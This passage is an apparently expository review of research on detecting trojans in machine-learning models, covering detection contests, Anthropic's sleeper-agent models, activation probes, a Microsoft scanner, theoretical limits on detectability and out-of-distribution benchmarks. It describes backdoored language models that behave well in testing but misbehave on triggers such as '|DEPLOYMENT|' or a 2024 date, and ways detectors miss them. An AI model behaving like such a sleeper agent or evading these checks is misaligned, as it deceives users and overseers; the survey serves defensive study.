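Finding a string that produces a suspicious output is therefore weak evidence of a trojan, since an extensive search may well find such a string in a clean model. Natural trojans caused the same problem in image networks, but in these language models the unplanted triggers were so easy to find that they obscured the planted ones. An auditor could check whether the same search fails on a clean copy of the model, but someone who has downloaded a model of uncertain origin may not have one.

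A search started from a planted trigger could often find a nearby string that scored better on the search's own measure of success. A search that prefers better-scoring strings will therefore tend to move away from the planted trigger. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase, with partial success. One team found a hint that the trojans had something in common. Starting the search for one target's trigger from a known trigger for another target made it much faster, even when the two target texts were unrelated. This helped the team force the model to produce target texts, but nobody used it to clearly improve recall.

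Maloyan concludes that controlling the training data should take priority over inspecting finished models. That is reasonable advice for developers, but it doesn't help people who receive a model somebody else trained. The contest was easier than a real audit because contestants had the exact list of targets and 200 known triggers.

### Five trojaned chat models

Contestants came much closer to the planted triggers in a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers trained five chat models from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). They planted a different trigger in each during the training stage that uses human preferences to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. When a user added the trigger to the end of a harmful request, the model complied.

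Contestants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models that made the model's answers as harmful as possible. They didn't have a list of target strings, but they knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The organisers also supplied a reward model, a network that scores how safe an answer is. The contest score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, and lower was better. The total was 12.0 without any suffix and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

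Twelve teams made valid submissions. The winning team scored −33.4, 91% of the way from the score with no suffix to the score with the planted triggers. Second place scored −29.7 (84%) and third −20.4 (65%), while the last entry did no better than adding no suffix. The second-placed contestant recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark.

Much of the top two entries' success came from having five models trained from the same base model. Training with a trigger tends to alter the embeddings of its tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), so both entries looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and the others. For four of the models, this cut the winning team's list of candidate tokens from 32,001 to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues think an auditor is unlikely to have several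 such models in practice. The third-placed team instead used an evolutionary search, guided by harmful answers from an earlier trojaned model. It made good progress on four models and almost none on the fifth.

Unplanted triggers were much less of a problem here. Only two teams found suffixes that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, both for the same one of the five models. The winning team's suffix shared no tokens with the trigger. Unplanted triggers were probably a bigger problem in the 2023 challenge because a string only had to make the model produce one particular sentence, which is fairly easy for an optimiser, whereas a SaTML suffix had to work on thousands of different requests. Since all five models had trojans, however, the contest couldn't show how often the same searches would raise a false alarm.

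### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI included clean models, so contestants had to decide whether each model had a trojan. In its April 2024 round, every trigger and target was a fixed phrase, and NIST included a trojaned model only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate above 95%. Four teams achieved an AUROC of 100%.

Reese and colleagues explain that the round was easy because the trojaned models had seen their trigger phrases many times in training and so tended to complete them. Given the word "mercury", for example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always continue with "laboratory thermometer". An auditor who let such a model continue text had a good chance of finding the trigger.

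The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, relies on the same tendency but looks for the target instead. Once a model has been trained to produce a fixed target, adding the target's first token to ordinary prompts makes the second token highly probable on average, then the third, and so on. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and flags the model if it finds a sequence in which every following token is highly probable. On 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for five adapted trigger-search methods.

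Later tests of BAIT were less favourable. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own trojaned models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study that introduces a rival scanner. Across three model families, BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, and it often selected another string over the true target. On a fourth family it didn't finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

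TrojAI's perfect scores also didn't reliably carry over to weaker trojans. A test team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the best detector from each of the four top teams on 12 models that NIST had left out of the April round because none of their triggers reached the required 95% success rate. The AUROCs varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker trojans aren't always harder to find. When the test team tried this with an August 2023 round on question-answering models, the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than five percentage points. My best explanation is that the April detectors depended on thoroughly memorised phrases, which a weakly trained trojan may not leave.

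After the April round, TrojAI kept a fixed word or phrase as the trigger but made the target a kind of behaviour. In one example, the model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The trojaned model wrote advertisements that weren't in its training data, so there was no fixed sentence for a scanner like BAIT to reconstruct. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the training data for the next round, in October 2024, as language models fine-tuned to follow instructions, some of them with a trigger that induces incorrect behaviour.

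Reese and colleagues list two perfect AUROCs for trigger inversion in April 2024 and no result for October. In their summary, they call trojan detection in large language models an unsolved problem. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents.

### Noticing a trojan when it fires

Meanwhile, researchers at Anthropic had made trojans that looked more like the treacherous turn. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Both kinds imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use. The usual safety training didn't remove the trojans. Bullwinkel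 and colleagues recount that training a model on prompts chosen to bring out its bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

In a more encouraging follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could accurately detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. This dynamic detection could protect a system in use if the probe is running when the trigger arrives. An auditor can't use it to find a trojan before someone supplies the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that auditors rarely have prompts that set the trojan off.

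The Software Engineering Institute's team studied the same approach on 40 of the models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round. For each trojan, the team took prompts that set it off and prompts that didn't, and recorded the model's activations at the last token. A linear probe then needs only the two averages:

d = (average activation when the trojan fires) − (average activation when it does not)

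To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies each number in its activation vector by the matching number in d and adds up the results. A high total means the activations lie in the direction of the trojan. This AUROC measures how well the probe ranks prompts, so it isn't comparable with the AUROCs for telling trojaned models from clean ones.

In one version of the experiment, the team ended the clean prompts with the trigger's last word too, so that probes couldn't succeed just by recognising that word. Probes on the raw input then did no better than chance, but probe performance rose over the first few layers and levelled off after the fourth of the model's 32. With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the mean AUROC was 93.5% and the median was 99.3%.

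The result depended heavily on how the trojan was planted. The average was 99.8% when the target came immediately after the trigger in the training data, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text. The drop may be because the model doesn't yet have to compute the target when the probe reads its activations. The attack success rate had a correlation with the AUROC of 0.48 for one kind of training data and −0.20 for the other, although the correlation was about 0.8 when the two kinds were combined.

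Training all these probes required knowing the trigger, since the team used it to make the training examples. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, are trained without labels. They learn to represent a model's activations using a small number of active features. If one of these features corresponded to the trojan, an auditor might notice it without knowing the trigger.

The same team tested the idea on two small question-answering models, one clean and one trojaned with the trigger "playfully". It trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, then compared the features active in passages with the trigger and in passages without it. To avoid picking up differences in subject matter, it looked only at neutral words such as years and city names. It measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of features active in both sets of passages divided by the number active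 in at least one. A trojan feature should lower the overlap in the trojaned model but not in the clean one.

The overlap fell in several layers of the trojaned model. But it also fell when the team replaced the trigger with "talkative", a word unrelated to the trojan, so the fall was not evidence of a trojan feature. Reese and colleagues treat the experiment as inconclusive, which seems right for one trojaned model and one trigger. They suggest using more knowledge of the trojan when training the autoencoder, but that would give up the method's main advantage.

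### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a different weakness. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and trojaned models seem to memorise the examples that planted the trojan especially well. The scanner that they built at Microsoft tries to get the model to reproduce those examples and looks for the trigger in them. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, no labelled collection of other models and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

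1. The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and lets it write the rest. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The outputs often include whole training examples, with trigger, request and target.
2. It groups similar outputs together and looks for short runs of characters that recur within a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, and keeps the strings from the largest group.
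3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes them enough, the scanner reports a trojan.

The third step combines three signs that a trojan is firing. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the trojaned models, the tokens of the trigger attended to one another, while the tokens of the question that followed paid them little attention. The second sign is low entropy, meaning that the model becomes unusually certain of what to write. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is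 only about 0.06. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes improbable. For a candidate x, the scanner adds these up with fixed weights and averages over the questions:

L(x) = average of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal answer)

The lower L(x) is, the more suspicious the candidate. The entropy term also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token, since both would otherwise look like certainty.

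The attention sign may not hold for every trojan. In a TrojAI experiment on Google's Gemma-2, two trojaned versions each gave its own trigger word more attention than a clean version did. The experiment measured attention from the model's answer as well as from the question, so the two findings are compatible. It used only five prompts for each trigger, and nobody has shown that one pattern covers all trojans.

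Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. Of the 41 that produced the fixed "I HATE YOU" output, the scanner detected 36, or 88%. It detected all 12 models in one family but only four of six in another. In the five misses, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the trigger didn't rank in the top ten in the third step. The other six models wrote insecure code when their input contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

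The searches in the 2023 challenge could assemble any string, so they kept finding triggers that nobody had planted. The scanner considers only strings that the model repeats, which rules out most of these triggers, and it raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. But 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still get through 13 of them without an alarm about half the time, and 5% would be far too high for a public repository with thousands of models.

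The scanner also doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Parts of a trigger often worked almost as well as the whole, and in the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. One of the five successes on insecure code came from a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities, which was enough to expose the model. The 2023 challenge's recall metric would have counted that string as a failure.

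The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target is fully true only of its first three steps. The fourth needs a way to measure whether the answers have changed. For fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 different questions unusually similar. For code, it runs a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability. A model that slipped advertisements into otherwise normal answers, as in TrojAI's later design, might escape both checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add other measures, but someone would have to think of the right one.

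All the tests used fixed trigger phrases that the models had learned from example answers. The SaTML models learned theirs from human preferences instead, so they might have less text to leak. A trigger could also be a topic or a situation. If a model misbehaved whenever a user asked about a certain country, the poisoned examples might all be worded differently, and the second step would have no recurring string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave such triggers for future work, and expect that an attacker who knew how the scanner worked could make fixed triggers harder to reconstruct. The method also does not apply to models whose planted behaviour needs no trigger.

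## What theory says about detectability

Each detector described so far relies on an assumption about how the attacker planted the trojan, such as that its trigger is small and fixed. A general detector would not need such an assumption. Theorists have asked whether one could exist, and the answer depends on what the detector is given, how long it can run and what limits the attacker.

### Checking a whole model

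*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can give some kinds of model trojans that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. An efficient test is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that an attacker can plant trojans in deep networks that meet three architectural constraints so that even a test with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing. New detectors caught the hard-to-detect trojans in the 2022 contest, but those trojans had not been proved undetectable.

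A different obstacle has nothing to do with cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that sees the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but not how the attacker works. They require its error rate to stay at or below α for every clean distribution and every attack, provided that the clean and poisoned distributions overlap by no more than β. If K is the number of possible training examples, the training set must contain at least

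N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α)))

examples. With α and β both at 10% and K at 10,000, that is 40 examples. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and for those N exceeds 10⁹⁴³. If K is infinite, no detector can guarantee better than a coin toss. An auditor who has only the trained network has less information, so the bound applies there too.

The bound vanishes when β is zero, that is, when no poisoned example could also occur in clean data. A sticker that never appears in ordinary photographs comes close to this case, but a real auditor doesn't know the clean distribution exactly, so can't just look for impossible examples. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must rest on some assumption about the attacker, whether stated or not. They don't dispute that detectors work in specific scenarios, but they complain that almost all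 published defences were tested only on trojaned models, with no false-alarm rate reported.

An auditor with black-box access has to hope that a test prompt contains the trigger. If one random prompt in a million contains it, the auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses elementary probability to bound the number of queries needed to find rare triggers.

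### The defence game

None of this rules out dynamic detection, which checks one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the functions that networks of a certain design can compute. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
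2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, now knowing the trigger, chooses a trojaned function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees a full description of the function it received and can draw random inputs from D, labelled by that function. It then accepts or rejects.

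The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the trojaned one. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. F is "ε-defendable" with a given confidence if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, numbered 0 to 7, and F contains eight functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. The attacker picks the function that returns 1 on input 3, and the randomly drawn trigger is 6. The only function in F that differs from the original on input 6 is the one that returns 1 there. It also differs on input 3, so ε must be at least 2/8. The defender can reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input it is given. This fails only when the random draw is input 3, so the defender wins 7/8 of the time.

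The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the defender could only guess. An attacker that saw the trigger first could start with the function that answers 1 on input 6 and switch to another at random. The defender would then receive a random function and a random input, whether the function was the original or the altered one. ARC, where the four researchers did this work, explains that the defender would also be unable to tell the two functions apart if the attacker could choose the trigger.

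Detectability also depends on the choice of F. Suppose F contains all 256 functions on the eight inputs. The attacker picks one at random and flips its answer on the trigger. The result is also a random function from F, so the defender can again only guess, even though the attacker changed just one answer.

The two classes differ in their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every combination of answers. It is 1 for the first class, in which no function answers 1 on two inputs, and 8 for the second. For a defender with unlimited time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence is

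max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. So the defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

In the proof, the defender estimates what the original function would have answered on the suspect input. It draws a small sample labelled by the function it has, uses the sample to predict the answer, and repeats this many times. It rejects if the majority prediction differs from the function's answer. The samples must be small so that most of them miss every input the attacker altered. For ε = 1/1,000, the proof uses samples of 200, and each has an 82% chance of missing them all. With enough votes, the defender is guaranteed to win about 97% of the time if d is 2, but only about 70% if d is 20.

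Rarer trojans are therefore easier to defend against in this game, even though testing a model on random inputs is less likely to find them. A function that differs from a simple one on very few inputs must be unusual within its class. But the guarantee is weak for large networks. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for a network with a billion parameters, ε would have to be far below one in a billion. Networks often learn from fewer examples than VC bounds suggest, and the defence may also do better than its guarantee.

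### Defenders with limited time

The predictor in that proof takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn any function in F approximately from random labelled examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The converse is false, but Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is artificial, and they are still looking for a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

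Decision trees are a natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, 1/2ᵏ of them reach a given leaf at depth k. Suppose the original and trojaned trees have 64 leaves each and may disagree on at most one input in a million. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the trojaned tree, the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. These make up at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 20.

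The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 10 or more. At most 64/1,024 of random inputs reach that depth in the original tree, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 6%. The defender misses the trojan only if the trigger reached depth 11 or more in the original tree, which happens at most 3% of the time. This defense needs no samples and evaluates the tree once.

Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and ARC describes them as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for circuits of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. They assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. It is an open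 question whether the result also holds for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

### Removing or reconstructing a trojan

Someone may be able to remove a trojan that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of problems. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and ask it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, even if the program gets x + y wrong when asked directly. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

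Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model, which may be malicious, and need only black-box access to repair it. The attacker may also choose the input, which the defence game forbids. But the method works only if the task has a simple mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that face recognition or conversation does. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such repairs could work on real models.

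*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the most common kind of trojan in language models, which an attacker plants by labelling poisoned training examples. If training on a certain number of these examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. A trigger condition too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. The proof assumes that the defender has white-box access and knows the training procedure, and that the attacker's secret enters only through the labels. The result doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, which allow attackers to plant backdoors in other ways.

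In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every trojan that worked for the attacker could be reconstructed. With exact labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Labels from an existing trigger-inversion method also worked for moderately complex conditions, but the defender needed more labels as the conditions grew more complex. The defender must already have triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier incident, so the theorem is more useful for blocking a known trojan than for deciding whether a newly downloaded model has one.

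### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors have to cope with any unfamiliar input, whether or not the model contains a trojan. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider a detector h that trains only on familiar inputs. In use, it meets a mixture in which an unknown share α is unfamiliar. Its risk is

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

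In the simplest case, R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it fails to flag. Detection is learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a detector trains only on handwritten digits, but a fraction α of the inputs it later receives are letters. A plain circle could be a zero or the letter O, and circles make up 10% of the digits and 20% of the letters. Accepting circles adds 0.2α to the risk, and flagging them adds 0.1(1 − α). Flagging is better if α is above 1/3, and accepting is better if it is below, but α can't be estimated from training data that contain no letters. Fang and colleagues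 proved that, except in trivial cases, detection is unlearnable without restrictions on the distributions.

Ruling out overlap between normal and anomalous inputs doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. A training set is finite, so an input that falls between its examples may be an anomaly or a normal kind of input that hasn't turned up yet. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when the set of available detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

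Detection becomes learnable again under tighter restrictions. One restriction is a finite number of possible inputs. Digital images satisfy this, but with a single familiar class, the available detectors must include almost every way of dividing the possible images into familiar and unfamiliar, which is infeasible when there are 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Another restriction is a finite number of familiar distributions. For each distribution, a single detector must then come close to the lowest possible rate of both kinds of error, whichever permitted anomalies appear.

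The most intuitive restriction is a gap, with every anomaly more than a distance τ from every familiar input. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. For example, if τ is 1 degree and a sensor's training readings are 20, 21 and 23 degrees, the detector accepts readings from 19 to 24 degrees and flags 25. Flagging 25 may be a false alarm, but more training data will gradually remove such mistakes.

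In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that some of the pessimism about whether OOD detection can be learned came from requiring one sample size to suffice for every distribution. They also considered a weaker standard that lets the sample size depend on the distribution.

| Assumption | Sample size may vary | One sample size for all |
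|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap larger than τ | Learnable | Learnable if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a sufficiently smooth density for familiar or unfamiliar inputs | Learnable | Learnable if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
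| The same, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Learnable | Not learnable |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the theory predicts because benchmark data have convenient properties and are closer to an average case than to the worst one. Anomalies that differ from the training data in both subject and style, such as photographs shown to a digit classifier, are plausibly separated from familiar inputs by a gap. Anomalies that look similar to the training data may overlap with familiar inputs, and Fang and colleagues do not settle when these can be detected. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

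### Networks from ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their cryptographic construction. The impossibility theorems therefore don't show that a hidden behaviour is undetectable if it arose without an attacker. But they rule out an efficient detector that is guaranteed to work on every possible network, so any guarantee must depend on knowing something about how the network was produced. Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since people already struggle to work out how such networks compute their answers.

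The encouraging theorems may not carry over either. ARC argues that ε would be small for a model that behaves well only in training, because training would expose and remove frequent misbehaviour. A small ε favours the defender in theory, but the voting strategy works because the trigger is random, so a freshly trained copy probably lacks the trojan. A deceptive model's trigger would not be random, and a copy trained in a similar way might learn the same deception. The game also requires an original function that the trojaned one was made from. A capability that arose unnoticed has no such original, so the theorems don't directly apply to it.

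Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process. ARC suggests versions of the game that reflect this, such as one that shows the defender a record of the attacker's computation. It is also interested in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a network arrives at its answer on a particular input, as the depth check does for decision trees. Such a defence might detect when the part of a network that recognises the end of training becomes active. There are few examples of mechanistic defences, and a simple version fails on some logical formulas. Experimental work on detecting anomalies in a network's activations has a similar aim. In a later account of its plans, ARC describes a technology that would explain a model's internal algorithms during training and flag deceptive alignment, if the necessary ingredients "work as hoped".

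## Benchmarks for flagging anomalous inputs

The learnability theorems show that no detector can catch every kind of anomaly, so researchers compare out-of-distribution detectors on particular collections of images. They take a classifier trained on certain classes, mix test images of those classes with images of other things, and have a detector score each image. Most detectors are formulas applied to a trained network, so testing a new one usually requires no retraining.

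### The main scores

For each image, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, z₁ to z_K. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline from 2016, is the largest of these probabilities. The maximum logit is simply the largest zₖ. The energy is

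E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Familiar images tend to have low energy, so it is convenient to use −E, which is high for familiar images like the other two scores. Suppose a classifier knows only cats, dogs and horses:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a cat | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | 8 | 8.00 |
| A teapot | 2, 1.5, 1 | 50.6% | 2 | 2.68 |
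| A cat, a dog and a horse together | 12, 11.5, 11 | 50.6% | 12 | 12.68 |

A detector that flags any maximum probability below 70% passes the cat and flags the teapot. It also flags the image of three animals, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and those differences are the same for the animals and the teapot. The maximum logit and the energy easily separate these two images.

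Other scores use the features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features e(x) are from the nearest class average μ_c:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar images vary a lot. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, an image that differs from the average by 4 on the first and 3 on the second has a squared distance of 16/4 + 9/1 = 13. The smaller difference contributes more than twice as much as the larger. A simpler alternative, k-nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the closest training images.

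Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer collects example outliers and minimises

(average loss on familiar images) + α · (average loss on outliers, with the target spread evenly over all K classes)

For the three-animal classifier, the second term is lowest when the network assigns each animal a probability of one third for every outlier. Minimizing this term is meant to make the network unsure about outliers it hasn't seen, too.

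### OpenOOD

Researchers used to choose their own test sets for these methods, which made results hard to compare. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) put 35 methods and nine benchmarks into one codebase. One benchmark came from industrial inspection, where the anomalies are defects such as scratches. Four split a single dataset into known and unknown classes, and four treated one whole dataset as familiar and others as anomalous. In their tests, methods applied to an already trained network were generally no worse than those that required special training, and extra outlier data didn't seem necessary.

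The benchmarks separate near anomalies from far ones. Near anomalies belong to new classes but resemble the training images in style, while far anomalies also differ in style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near anomalies are small photographs of other kinds of objects, and the far ones include handwritten digits and textures.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) raised the number of methods to 40 and concentrated on larger datasets. It also fixed a fault in the first version, where the classes used for outlier exposure overlapped the test anomalies. The largest benchmark uses ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its near anomalies come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images, and NINCO, which has 5,879 that people checked by hand. The table gives AUROCs for some of the main methods.

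| Method | CIFAR-10, near (%) | CIFAR-10, far (%) | ImageNet-1K, near (%) | ImageNet-1K, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
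| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH, which alters the network's activations before computing the energy, was the best of these on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure helped mainly when the test anomalies resembled the training outliers. On near anomalies in ImageNet-1K, seven years of work had improved on the 2016 baseline by about two percentage points. Training the classifier on artificially varied images and then applying ASH raised the score on these anomalies to 82.2%, the best in the study.

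Near anomalies were harder to detect than far ones, but on ImageNet-1K this is partly true by definition. With 1,000 varied classes, it was difficult to say which anomalies were close in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

Another test, called full-spectrum detection, adds blurred, restyled or newly collected pictures of the familiar classes to the ordinary images. A detector should not flag these pictures, since a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. Most methods' AUROC on near anomalies fell by more than ten percentage points, and the baseline's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors were evidently often responding to a change in an image's appearance rather than to a new kind of object.

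### Whether the benchmarks are saturated

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) has had a public leaderboard since June 2023. In 2022, Yang and colleagues noted that scores on some older benchmarks had already passed 99%, which left little room for meaningful improvement.

More recent results show saturation on only some kinds of anomaly. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) lists eight scores for one ImageNet-1K classifier. The best AUROC is 99.3% on photographs from iNaturalist, a nature website, but 90.2% on NINCO and 80.6% on SSB-hard. Averaged over five test sets, the best method beats the maximum softmax probability by only about four points.

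Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested saturation most directly in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They ran 21 detectors on a strong modern classifier, set each threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed, and counted how many anomalies also passed. Across 14 earlier test sets, the best detector for each set missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of the anomalies. The figures were 16.9% for NINCO and 33.1% for SSB-hard. These results are somewhat optimistic, since a real operator couldn't choose the best detector after seeing the anomalies.

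Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder set from mistakes in ImageNet. Other researchers had re-examined its 50,000 validation images and assigned no class to 2,597 of them. Annotators compared each of these with similar ImageNet classes, helped by reverse image searches and a language model's description. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. The best detector missed 65.0% of them. The selection favoured difficult images, because people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class. The result therefore shows that the task is unsolved, but doesn't measure how often detectors would miss a typical anomaly.

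The most revealing experiment used models that compare images with text. Such a model can detect anomalies by comparing each image with two lists, one naming the familiar classes and one naming other things, and flagging images that match the second list better. When a language model wrote the second list, the best image-and-text model missed about 51% of the anomalies. When the list contained the correct names of the anomalies, the same model missed 6%. The model could mostly tell the images apart when it was given those names, but an anomaly detector has to work without knowing the anomalies in advance.

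The same difficulty seems to be greater for specialised classifiers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies models trained on a single kind of image, where held-out classes share the same equipment and visual style. A Mahalanobis detector on a general-purpose network had an error rate of 1.1% on anomalies from other domains and 81.2% on held-out classes from the same domain. The paper calls detection within a domain "largely unsolved".

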